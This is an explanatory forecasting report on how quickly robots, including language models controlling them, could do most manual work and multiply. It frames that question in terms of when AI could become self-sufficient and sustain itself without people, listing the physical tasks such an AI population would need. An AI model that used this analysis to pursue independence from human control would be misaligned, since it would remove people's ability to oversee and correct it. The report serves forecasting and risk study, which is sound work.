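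In one test of the second option, a VLA proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed far more tasks this way than under direct control, but did worse than the VLA alone because it overruled good proposals. Mythos Preview did so more than some weaker models. The language models helped on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all. Each model had only 36 attempts at these, but Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of them and several other models succeeded in a few. General reasoning added most on tasks the specialised system had not been trained to do, which are also where robots most need help.

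Small changes to the equipment also affected performance. When Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to identify an object and its distance, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Testing only without the cursor would have underestimated the model's success rate about fivefold. Evaluators could underestimate danger in the same way, since a model that looks harmless with one set of controls may be capable of harm with another.

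By November, newer models had beaten several of these results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, and GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. Yet in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at loading a washing machine ended with any laundry inside. The tasks did not include getting up from the floor, so they don't test the July result on standing.

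Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. By late November, language models held the top two places, ahead of every system built only for robots. On the five tests the company tracked from January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. On real robots, however, the top language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

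It is unclear why the newest models improved so quickly. Ilie and colleagues had attributed the progress in Project Fetch to general improvement, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to teach its models robotics. Among models released before October, coding skill predicted robot skill fairly well, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored far above that prediction. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training models specifically for robots, though its data cannot establish this. If it is right, forecasters can't rely only on the old relationship between coding and robot skill, because robot skill now also depends on the companies' choices about training.

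Even a model with better scores may misjudge its surroundings and so fail to apply what it knows. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misread the scene when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experiment was meant to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But it compares the same models on the same situations, which most measurements of the gap do not.

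### Where the 12% figure comes from

*Inside the AI Index* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of its report, states that robots succeed at "only 12% of real household tasks". According to the full report, the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household activities that researchers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to do. No physical robot took part, so the word "real" is misleading.

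The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest that uses this simulation, requires a simulated robot to search several rooms, handle many objects and work for minutes at a time without help. The contest's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 shows that the winning team completed 12.4% of its attempts on the hidden test. Its partial-credit score was 0.26, meaning it satisfied about a quarter of each task's goals on average. The winner was a small independent team, and neither Figure nor Physical Intelligence appears among the entrants, so the result may not reflect what the leading robot companies can do.

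Success rates also varied widely around the average. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the winning model almost solved some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others. The AI Index gives a very different figure for another simulated test, RLBench, in which the best system succeeded 89.4% of the time. RLBench's 18 tasks are much shorter, such as stacking objects or operating a simple mechanism. Figures from the same chapter could therefore be used to argue either that robots were nearly ready or that they were nearly useless.

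The 12% is now out of date. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), a report on the second-placed entry, the 2026 contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and seven house scenes instead of three. The 2025 winners entered again and came ninth, with 27.3% of attempts fully successful. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues report that their robot model's partial-credit score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks that appeared in both years. They had concluded that the 2025 model needed more training, and spent most of their effort on that.

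Larchenko and colleagues also gave 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through tools for looking and moving. Astra averaged 0.639, while their own model averaged 0.108. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the result doesn't show that language models are better at housework in general. The robot also has wheels, so it doesn't have to balance. Still, a general-purpose model succeeded at long tasks that a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations had failed.

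Partial-credit scores don't show how often a robot completes a task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives results by task for another entry. Cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom both scored 0.700, but the robot finished the pie in seven of ten attempts and the bathroom in only two. Making pizza scored 0.650 without one complete success. Ten attempts are also too few to prove that a robot can't do a task. A robot with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

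### Why demonstrations mislead

Robot videos are poor evidence of reliability because companies choose which attempts to publish. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88), and one success is enough for a clip. Editors also speed up the footage, sometimes tenfold. Figure's uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages was much better evidence because viewers could count the errors and see that the robot took about four times as long as an average worker.

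People may also be doing part of the work in robot demonstrations. In the closest thing to furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found, a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. A video of a humanoid robot from the company 1X watering plants did not appear to show autonomous work. A cleaning company, Loki Robotics, ran its robots for eight-hour shifts over more than six months, but remote operators stepped in for many unusual cases. Such help is reasonable in a business, but it makes the demonstrations much less informative about what robots could do without people.

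Viewers also tend to overestimate how well a robot's skill transfers beyond the task in a video. Someone who sees a person open a lock can safely infer that they could open most locks. But a robot may have practised on only that lock, and viewers can't tell this from the video. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume no transfer unless the developer has shown it.

Formal tests reduce these problems but do not remove them. Physical trials are expensive, so some results come from only a few trials. People also find ways to manipulate a test once it becomes important. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot systems on real arms. Some teams volunteered to judge but often left assessments unfinished, and the site now marks systems with few results. The essay also compares three leaderboards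 and finds no consistent order among the top systems.

### Why no single number can express the gap

Some summary figures are hard to interpret because they are purely relative. In Playground's index, GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the best robot model in the index in October 2024. This large improvement is compatible with Astra finishing only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. A new model can outscore an older one nearly every time and still fail most of these tasks if the older one finishes almost none of them.

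Even in years, the size of the robotics lag depends on which two thresholds a forecaster compares. Robots already pick warehouse items to a commercial standard, while the best language models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects from its own researchers, so the lag between those two thresholds is negative. The lag between producing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and assembling an unfamiliar piece of IKEA furniture is positive, but nobody yet knows how long it will be.

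An average over many tasks is also the wrong measure for some catastrophes. Suppose a self-sufficient AI population needed ten kinds of physical work, and machines could do nine with 99% reliability but could not do the tenth at all. The population would fail even though the machines' average reliability was 89%. A forecaster should therefore list the physical tasks that each catastrophe requires and track the weakest essential one, using results from real machines working in unfamiliar places without human help. Among the tasks needed for self-sufficiency, machines already routinely drive trucks around mines, but repair work is much further behind. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer.

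## Estimating when robots will be able to do most manual work

The date when robots can do most manual work depends on what holds them back now. If the problem is their controllers, capable robots should follow soon after progress in cognitive capability. If the problem is their bodies, better AI will help less, because engineers will still have to develop durable hands, motors and batteries and test how long they last.

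In their 2026 debate on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee repeatedly discussed whether robots are limited more by their controllers or their bodies. Cotra leans towards controllers. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate, and that self-sufficient AI is probably decades away.

### The case that controllers hold robots back

As Cotra points out, factories already produce thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful. Having a person operate a robot can help show whether its body or its controller is the limitation. If the robot can then do a job it couldn't do on its own, the limitation was its controller.

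People have in effect been testing what robot hardware can do under human control for almost eighty years. Damon Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), Tesla apparently hired people to steer them because the software could not tend a bar with hardware that was capable of it.

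Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so programmers had to specify every motion in advance. Binder also thinks simple hands can do a lot, because amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories could redesign the work too, for example by fixing a tool directly to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it.

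Binder also argues that an AI system that could do every remote job could operate a robot, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. This is nearly true by definition, because steering a robot from a distance is a remote job. The argument implies that good robot controllers will arrive no later than AI that can do every remote job, but Binder writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

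In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Counting from early 2026, that puts supremacy in about 2031. She thinks systems at that stage could learn robot control from much less data. She expects general-purpose robotics to develop as language models did, when training on a very broad range of material produced coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

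### The case that bodies hold robots back

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks focuses on robot hands. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

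A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

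Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit sound and pictures without losing what people need to understand them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Tesla and Figure were training their humanoids on video of human hands, which doesn't record the forces involved. A better learning method can't recover information that no sensor recorded, so a poor body can also prevent the controller from improving.

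Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, or after September 2035. In a separate list of dated predictions, he wrote that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Lee also doubts that robot hands are good enough, but puts more weight on energy use, wear and repair. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days. Understanding AI reports that a year or two ago, the G1, a common humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could carry a small load for about five minutes before it overheated. It then had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes, so it could work only 8% to 14% of the time. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes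 of rest, or 33% to 60% of the time. Understanding AI also reports that a few humanoids at Agility Robotics began to collapse whenever they crouched. After thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had bent so far that crouching disconnected a cable.

Legged robots can also fall and injure people. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid when it walks. This danger will delay the use of humanoids in homes, hospitals and shared workplaces. It matters much less in a factory without people, and would not matter at all if machines had outlived humanity.

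### Testing the two cases against each other

Controlling a robot remotely can show that its body is capable of a task, but not that it can do the task cheaply. Binder accepts that remote control was worthwhile only where people could not be physically present, so those robots never had to compete with ordinary workers on price. The operator also supplies more than intelligence. Brooks explains that an amputee using a hook, for example, still has muscles and tendons that sense force.

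The evidence on touch also has a weakness, because the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. She had learned the task with touch, and someone who had never had it might have learned another method. A reader raised this with Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that the woman works as a law clerk, that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. A robot could use a camera in its hand for that. Poor touch probably makes many tasks slower rather than impossible.

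Brooks and Binder also have different machines in mind. Brooks is criticising the promise of a humanoid that could replace a worker without any change to the workplace, whereas Binder expects the workplace to change. Both could be right, because in 2036 robot hands could still be far worse than human ones even if machines did most factory work with grippers, suction cups and tools bolted to their arms. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps once the world's machines had bigger knobs. Repair work is harder to redesign for robots, because faults occur in places that nobody planned for a robot to reach.

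Poor durability is a stronger objection to Binder than poor dexterity. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks, because working around the clock it would reach 1,000 hours in about 42 days. This assumes that the robot works as fast as the person and doesn't break down. Suppose it needs a repair every week, as in one of Lee's examples. At human speed it does $5,040 worth of work between repairs (168 × $30), so it is still worth running if each repair costs less than that. At a fifth of human speed it does only about $1,000 worth, and one new motor could cost that much. A faster controller would therefore make even a fragile body more economical.

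AI might also design better robot bodies. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo takes the extreme view that superintelligent AI would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. If the obstacle is only money and design effort, AI could remove much of it.

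But thinking faster does not shorten every test. A joint meant to run for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months to test at its normal load. Engineers can test many joints at once or increase the load, but some faults, like Agility's loose cable, may appear only in ordinary use. It therefore seems very unlikely that a durable robot could be developed within months. Robots that wore out quickly might arrive that soon, and they could be enough if factories replaced them fast.

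Overall, the evidence suggests that a robot's controller mainly limits which tasks it can do at all, while its body mainly limits whether it can do them all day at a reasonable cost.

### The dates that Cotra and Lee give

Cotra gives a better-than-even chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, by 2036, and thinks it could well come sooner. She had earlier called five to ten years plausible in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). Lee considers 20 years the earliest plausible date and gives less than a 10% chance that it happens by then. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

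This disagreement is easier to see as a difference in hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cotra's chance of more than 50% within ten years implies a constant rate above about 6.7% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067). Lee's chance of less than 10% within 20 years implies a constant rate below about 0.5% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.005). Cotra's rate is therefore at least about 13 times Lee's.

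That difference is mainly about whether today's robots count as adequate bodies for AI, and cognitive capability explains little of it. Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive capability for self-sufficiency within ten years, but that it would not have enough physical bodies to operate. Cotra replied that if AI became good enough to operate the robots that exist today, it might have many bodies, because robot production is growing.

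Cotra's ten-year forecast includes some chance that very capable AI would skip robots by developing tiny self-copying machines. This would tend to make her date too early as a forecast for capable robots. Her date could also be too late, because self-sufficiency requires far more than robots that can do most manual work. If AI becomes self-sufficient through robots, they will be able to do most manual work before then.

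Lee thinks robots with good enough motors and motor skill could still struggle to run chip factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind their machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies would by then have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that an AI system that learned efficiently could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Her first answer requires companies to automate chip factories while the experts are still there to learn from, which forecasters can monitor.

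### Waymo, Starship and the last percent

Lee relies heavily on reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases used to estimate a new one. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and low profit margins.

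Self-driving cars took longer still. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and a 2012 ride in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. Understanding AI reports that Waymo now operates in 11 cities. By August 2026, it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Many predictions made in the intervening years were wrong. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led the project at Google, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he never got one. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021.

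A robot's controller can take a long time to develop even when the hardware is already good. Waymo started with cars that worked well mechanically, but its controller took well over a decade to go from giving an impressive ride to running a service in several cities.

Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That improvement requires cutting failures by a factor of 100, or about 6.64 halvings (log₂ 100), which takes 3.3 years if failures halve every six months and 13.3 years if they halve every two years. The forecaster therefore needs to know the rate of improvement, which becomes harder to measure as failures become rarer. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a failure. For once in 10,000, the evaluator needs about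 30,000, or 2,500 hours of robot time for a five-minute task. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the last failures come from unusual situations that have little in common, so fixing one often does nothing for the next.

Robots that handle objects have not yet reached the first stage of this process outside controlled settings. Early in the year, Jacob Rintamaki (2026) argued in *The One Nine Thesis* that they could work at human speed with 90% general reliability, or "one nine", by the end of the year. In September, Figure's robots completed the whole task in only 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes.

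How reliable a robot needs to be depends on what happens after it fails. Brooks treats the rate of human intervention as the key measure for self-driving cars, because it determines profit. For self-sufficient AI, the key measure is the rate of failures that no machine can fix. If robots fail at 1% of tasks and other robots can fix 99% of those failures, only one task in 10,000 remains undone.

Lee expects the work left for people to be scattered across the world, with one person needed at a particular mine in Chile and another up a telephone pole. He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If he is right, machines could do most manual work long before they could operate without people.

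There are reasonable alternatives to Lee's reference classes. Cotra suggests solar panels and batteries, whose production grew predictably. Lee agrees that manufacturing becomes predictable once it has started, but does not agree that repairability does. Humanoids could also need less reliability than cars because, as Understanding AI notes, their mistakes may be less likely to kill someone.

Brooks applies the slow pattern to technology in general. He estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. But people did nearly all the research and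 installation in those examples, so the pattern is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the research. People would still have to build and install the first capable robots, however.

### What crowds and surveys expect

In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Unitree already sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500, so price is a small obstacle. The learning ability may be close too, since the robotics companies Generalist and Skild AI each announced a model that summer that could complete a new task after a single demonstration. The question sets no standard for speed, reliability or durability, so the 74% is not the chance that robots will be able to do most manual work by 2030.

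Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) asks about employment instead. These were its forecasts on 5 December 2026 for the change in the number of US workers between 2025 and 2035:

| Occupation | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Labourers and movers | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% |
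| Construction workers | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |

These figures suggest that forecasters don't expect robots to replace most manual workers by 2035. They are poor evidence of what robots will be able to do, because employment also depends on demand and on how many robots exist. In Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, the professional forecaster Nathan Metzger sees a good chance that robots will be able to do all construction jobs by 2035, although the crowd expects almost no change in the number of construction workers by then. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Metzger also thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent warehouse robots before 2030, while another professional forecaster, Yann Riviere, comments that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. In Metaculus' *Janitors and Cleaners*, Metzger expects adoption to be slow even after the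 robots are good enough.

Surveys of experts are less useful. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported one in which 53.7% of engineers expected "high-level adaptive autonomy" within five years, but that phrase is too vague to show when they expected robots to have any particular ability. The engineers named high implementation cost as a barrier more often than any other (73.4%).

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a much larger survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, it was 2116, compared with 2164 in the previous survey. The 69-year gap between the two dates mostly shows how much such answers depend on the wording of the question. It does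 not measure a lag in robotics, because both questions include manual work.

### A procedure for dating capable robots

Since these sources set such different standards, a forecaster should fix the standard before choosing a date. It needs four parts, and the figures here are examples:

- Task set: machines can do 80% of physical work tasks, weighted by the hours that people spend on them.
- Reliability: machines complete 99.9% of attempts without human help, including rescues by other machines, and run for 1,000 hours between repairs.
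- Cost: a completed task costs no more than it would with human labour, counting repairs, energy and computing.
- Transfer: the machines meet these standards in unfamiliar buildings with unfamiliar objects, after at most an hour of new training data.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) is a starting point for the task set. It matches robots' technical capabilities to the tasks in each occupation, and cites work by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who score whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A forecast of self-sufficient AI must instead cover every essential physical task.

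The next step is to have skilled operators control existing robots through a sample of the tasks for full shifts. If they can meet the standards for reliability and cost, the robots' hardware is good enough and what they lack is a capable controller. If they can't, the hardware is probably inadequate, although the operators may also be unable to feel what the robot touches well enough.

The forecaster then gives a date range under each answer. For the 80% standard, the evidence supports something like the following, as a judgement and not a calculation:

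| Main bottleneck | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 2029 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Bodies | 2036 | 2046 | 2070 |

The 2034 median adds three years for training, testing and selling the robots to Cotra's date of about 2031 for supremacy in AI research. The late end allows for slower AI progress than Cotra expects, and for robots taking until 2040 if they need the 14 years Waymo took to get from its first rides to its present service. If bodies are the bottleneck, the estimate is 2046, which adds ten years for developing durable machines to about 2036, the earliest date Brooks's forecast allows for even minimal dexterity. The late end in this case is a little before 2076, Lee's median for the harder standard of self-sufficiency.

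Faster progress in AI can lengthen the robotics lag if bodies are the bottleneck. Suppose the cognitive threshold is parity in AI research, which on Cotra's dates comes in about 2030. The lag is then about 4 years if controllers are the bottleneck and 16 if bodies are. If parity came in 2028 instead, controllers would be ready at least two years earlier, so the 4-year lag would stay the same or shrink. The date for bodies would hardly change, so the 16-year lag would grow to almost 18.

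The two answers can also apply to different tasks at once. Better controllers might let machines do 80% of manual work in the mid-2030s while a few repair jobs still needed a robotic hand that nobody could build. The first row of the table would then be right for most of the economy. But if even one of those repair jobs was essential to keeping AI self-sufficient, the second row would be the better guide to when AI could sustain itself, unless the machines found a way to do without that job.

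## Estimating how fast robots could multiply

Once robots can do most manual work, their effect will depend on how many of them exist. At first people will build them, so growth will depend on human-run factories, workers and parts suppliers. Later, machines may build more machines, and growth could then compound. Forecasters measure this growth by the robot doubling time, the time it takes for the stock of robots and other actuators to double.

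### How many robots people make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates factory production of five kinds of robots in 2025 and its growth rate since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
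| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust that projection, because doubling is easy while numbers are growing from a few hundred to a few thousand, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because customers use those robots for inspection and security.

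Production has kept growing quickly in 2026, though the exact rate is unknown. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower worldwide counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Counts differ even for AgiBot, the largest maker. IDC credits it with just over 8,600 humanoids, while the company gives 9,700 in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

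The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference of roughly six months' growth at the present rate. This uncertainty matters little to a forecast for the 2030s, but the growth rate matters much more. IDC's 432% rise over a year implies a doubling time of five months, and the 22,000 count, up nearly 300%, implies six.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC expects worldwide shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If that is a yearly figure and 2026 ends at about 50,000, production would have to double about once a year, which is half the present pace.

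Much of the demand still comes from novelty. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots perform and guide visitors at a theme park in Hengqin, and that another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores. But some wheeled AgiBot machines inspect tablets on a production line, which is closer to the work that would sustain mass production.

### What a surge in demand could do

Demand would change if robots became able to do most manual jobs. To estimate how factories would respond, Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies. For each product, they compared the yearly multiplier (one year's production divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock.

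| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

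Denain and Rivière applied the speed-up range from the most comparable cases, 1.4 to 2.2, to a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production is about 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to doubling every nine months, which multiplies production by 2.52 each year (2^(12/9)). A speed-up of 1.4 raises the yearly multiplier to 3.53, and three years of that growth gives 200,000 × 3.53³, or about 8.8 million a year. A speed-up of 2.2 gives about 34 million. They give the result as roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

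Wars are an imperfect guide because governments could order car makers to build tanks, and no robot company has that power. But a machine that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table. The comparison also ignores possible shortages of particular parts, so Denain and Rivière made a second estimate from factories and components.

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, although a company can convert an existing car factory in 6 to 10 months. Production therefore can't rise much above its earlier trend in the first months after a surge.

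Factory space is less of a problem. Agility Robotics' RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assumed that it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. RoboFab actually makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below the output that the estimate assumes. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and car assembly is similar work, so the assumption is reasonable.

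Most components are plentiful; manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for example. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, compact sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year (3 million ÷ 6 or 2 million ÷ 4). This assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, although other industries also need them.

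The limit could be even lower for robots with good hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then cover only about 170,000 humanoids. Warehouse and light factory work doesn't need such hands, so the lower limit matters more for the repair jobs that are hardest for robots.

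Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any surge, and think a surge could raise it 10 to 30 times. Production of other parts would also have to grow. The present supply of torque sensors is enough for only 1.25 million humanoids, as is the supply of high-resolution encoders (sensors that measure a joint's position).

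These are their estimates for yearly production at the end of 2030, three years after the surge.

| Type | Achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière call the 1.5 to 3 million humanoids "clearly achievable". The expected quadrupling of reducer supply would be enough for only two million, even if no other industry bought reducers. To reach the upper half of the range, manufacturers would have to expand faster or design robots with fewer reducers. They probably would if demand surged, but three million is less certain than "clearly achievable" implies.

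Even ten million humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If each robot worked three shifts a day, the robots made in a year would do the work of 30 million people, or 3% of a billion manual workers.

This scenario assumes, rather than predicts, that demand surges at the end of 2027. Robots probably will not be able to do most manual work until the 2030s, so the scenario's most useful result is that production would take about three years after a surge in demand to reach several million humanoids a year. If the surge came later, the industry would already be larger and could reach that level in less time.

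### The three phases of an industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary managers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots that help build robots. Forethought examines what happens without those limits. It describes three phases of an "industrial explosion", in which growth in physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines without human labour.

- AI-directed human labour: people still do the physical work, but AI systems plan it and guide each worker.
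- Fully autonomous robot factories: robots and other actuators replace the workers. No single robot copies itself. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make more machines.
- Nanotechnology: very small machines build a wide range of structures, and multiply faster because small things take less time to build.

Forethought estimates that the first phase would raise physical output about tenfold without capable robots. AI guidance would roughly double output by bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, better planning would roughly triple it by bringing ordinary companies closer to the best ones, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would roughly double it again by moving into manual work. Together, these multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

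Each of these factors is doubtful. The manual workforce can double only where at least as many other people are able and willing to join it. The threefold gain for companies also looks too high. In US data cited in Binder's series of posts on growth after AGI, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. The third part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity between plants to things AI could improve, such as management and worker education. That suggests a gain closer to 20% than to 200%.

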